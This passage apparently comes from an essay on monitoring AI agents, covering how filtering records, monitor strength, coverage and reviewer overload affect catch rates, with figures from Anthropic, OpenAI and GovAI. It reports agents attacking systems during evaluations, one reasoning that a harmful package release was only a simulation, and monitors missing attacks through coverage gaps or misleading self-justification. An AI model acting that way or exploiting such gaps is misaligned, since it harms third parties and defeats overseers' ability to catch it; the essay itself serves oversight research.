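Raw records also make it possible to recover from unforeseen failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged chats. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could later run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 were deliberate test attacks, and 62 were neither. Staff read the last 62, along with 30 of the test attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

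According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company's models caused security incidents during evaluations, the earliest in April 2026. Nobody noticed until Anthropic began rereading the transcripts about three months later. In one incident, the model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If the transcript contained that reasoning, a filter that removed the agent's own words would have hidden the model's excuse from the monitor, but also its recognition that the action could be a real attack.

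Reviewers can find misses that nobody thought to test for by reading a random sample of unflagged records, provided such misses are fairly common. If one unflagged record in a thousand is bad, they must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For rarer misbehaviour, they need constructed test cases.

Changing the monitor is a reason to compare its performance with and without the filter again. Suppose a company replaces the weak monitor in the table with the strong one and keeps the filter. The company sees its catch rate rise from 72% to 81%, but can't tell from the alarms that removing the filter would now raise it to 85%. A new agent is also a reason to measure r again, because it may leave evidence in parts of the input that the filter removes.

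### What companies report

AI companies also monitor the agents that do their internal work. This monitoring is often *offline*, meaning that it examines actions after they have happened. The companies test it with *synthetic attacks*, which are records constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, and that outsiders could not judge its overall effectiveness from those publications.

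Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a record that a monitor has flagged. For example, the second check in auto mode dismisses correct flags on some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

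The missing figures matter because the losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity. Its filter keeps the evidence in 90% of bad cases, and its monitor flags 90% of those. Later filters pass on 80% of the flagged records, and reviewers escalate 90% of the ones they receive. The company could truthfully report that its monitors flag 81% of synthetic attacks, yet the share of bad cases that it acts on would be

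0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.55

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model output they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends reporting the delay between an attack and its detection, and using synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the whole product but not to separate r from d, so it would help if companies also reported how often the decisive evidence passes the first filter.

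Coverage has already been a problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers don't disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. When internal OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved, so they missed the attack and would have missed it with either raw or filtered records.

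Some of this is improving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring had expanded to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. The company's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how well people oversee AI agents and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own results.

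### Giving a capable monitor everything

The simplest policy is to show the best available monitor the whole record. This avoids the cap that r imposes, and nobody has to predict which evidence will matter. The policy becomes more attractive as monitors improve.

Cost is the usual objection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes running the most capable monitors on all traffic as very costly, so developers tend to use cheaper ones widely and reserve the strong ones for riskier activity. If a company can afford to monitor only a randomly chosen share m of its traffic in raw form, it catches m × c of the bad cases. For the strong monitor in the table, this catches more than filtering all traffic only if m is above 95%. Choosing riskier traffic helps, but may not help enough. If the company reads only the riskier half, and that half contains 90% of the bad cases, it catches 76.5%,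 compared with 81% if it filters everything.

Reading everything can take little extra compute, however, if the model that just had the conversation does the reading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude has already processed the text, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harm that both Claude and the classifier missed. A model that a user has talked into helping might also be too lenient when it assesses the same conversation.

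Privacy limits human readers more than automated ones. Sumers and colleagues say that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. Summaries can contain the same secrets as the original conversations, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to both. Summaries protect users mainly by reducing how many originals people need to open. A company could let an automated monitor read the full record and still restrict what its staff see.

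Overload is a serious problem for people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and were asked at some point to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. This is a strong argument against relying on people to approve every step, but it is only weak evidence about filtering, because the testers and auto mode were different judges and also saw different information. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake.

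Overload is a weaker reason to filter a capable AI monitor's input than it used to be, but the agent's self-justification may be a more lasting one. A good excuse could still mislead a monitor that can process the whole record. Some monitors can still be shown the agent's words. Anthropic treats auto mode and the monitoring of written reasoning as complementary. Auto mode can stop a harmful command even if the agent concealed its motive, and monitoring the reasoning can catch a bad motive behind commands that look harmless.
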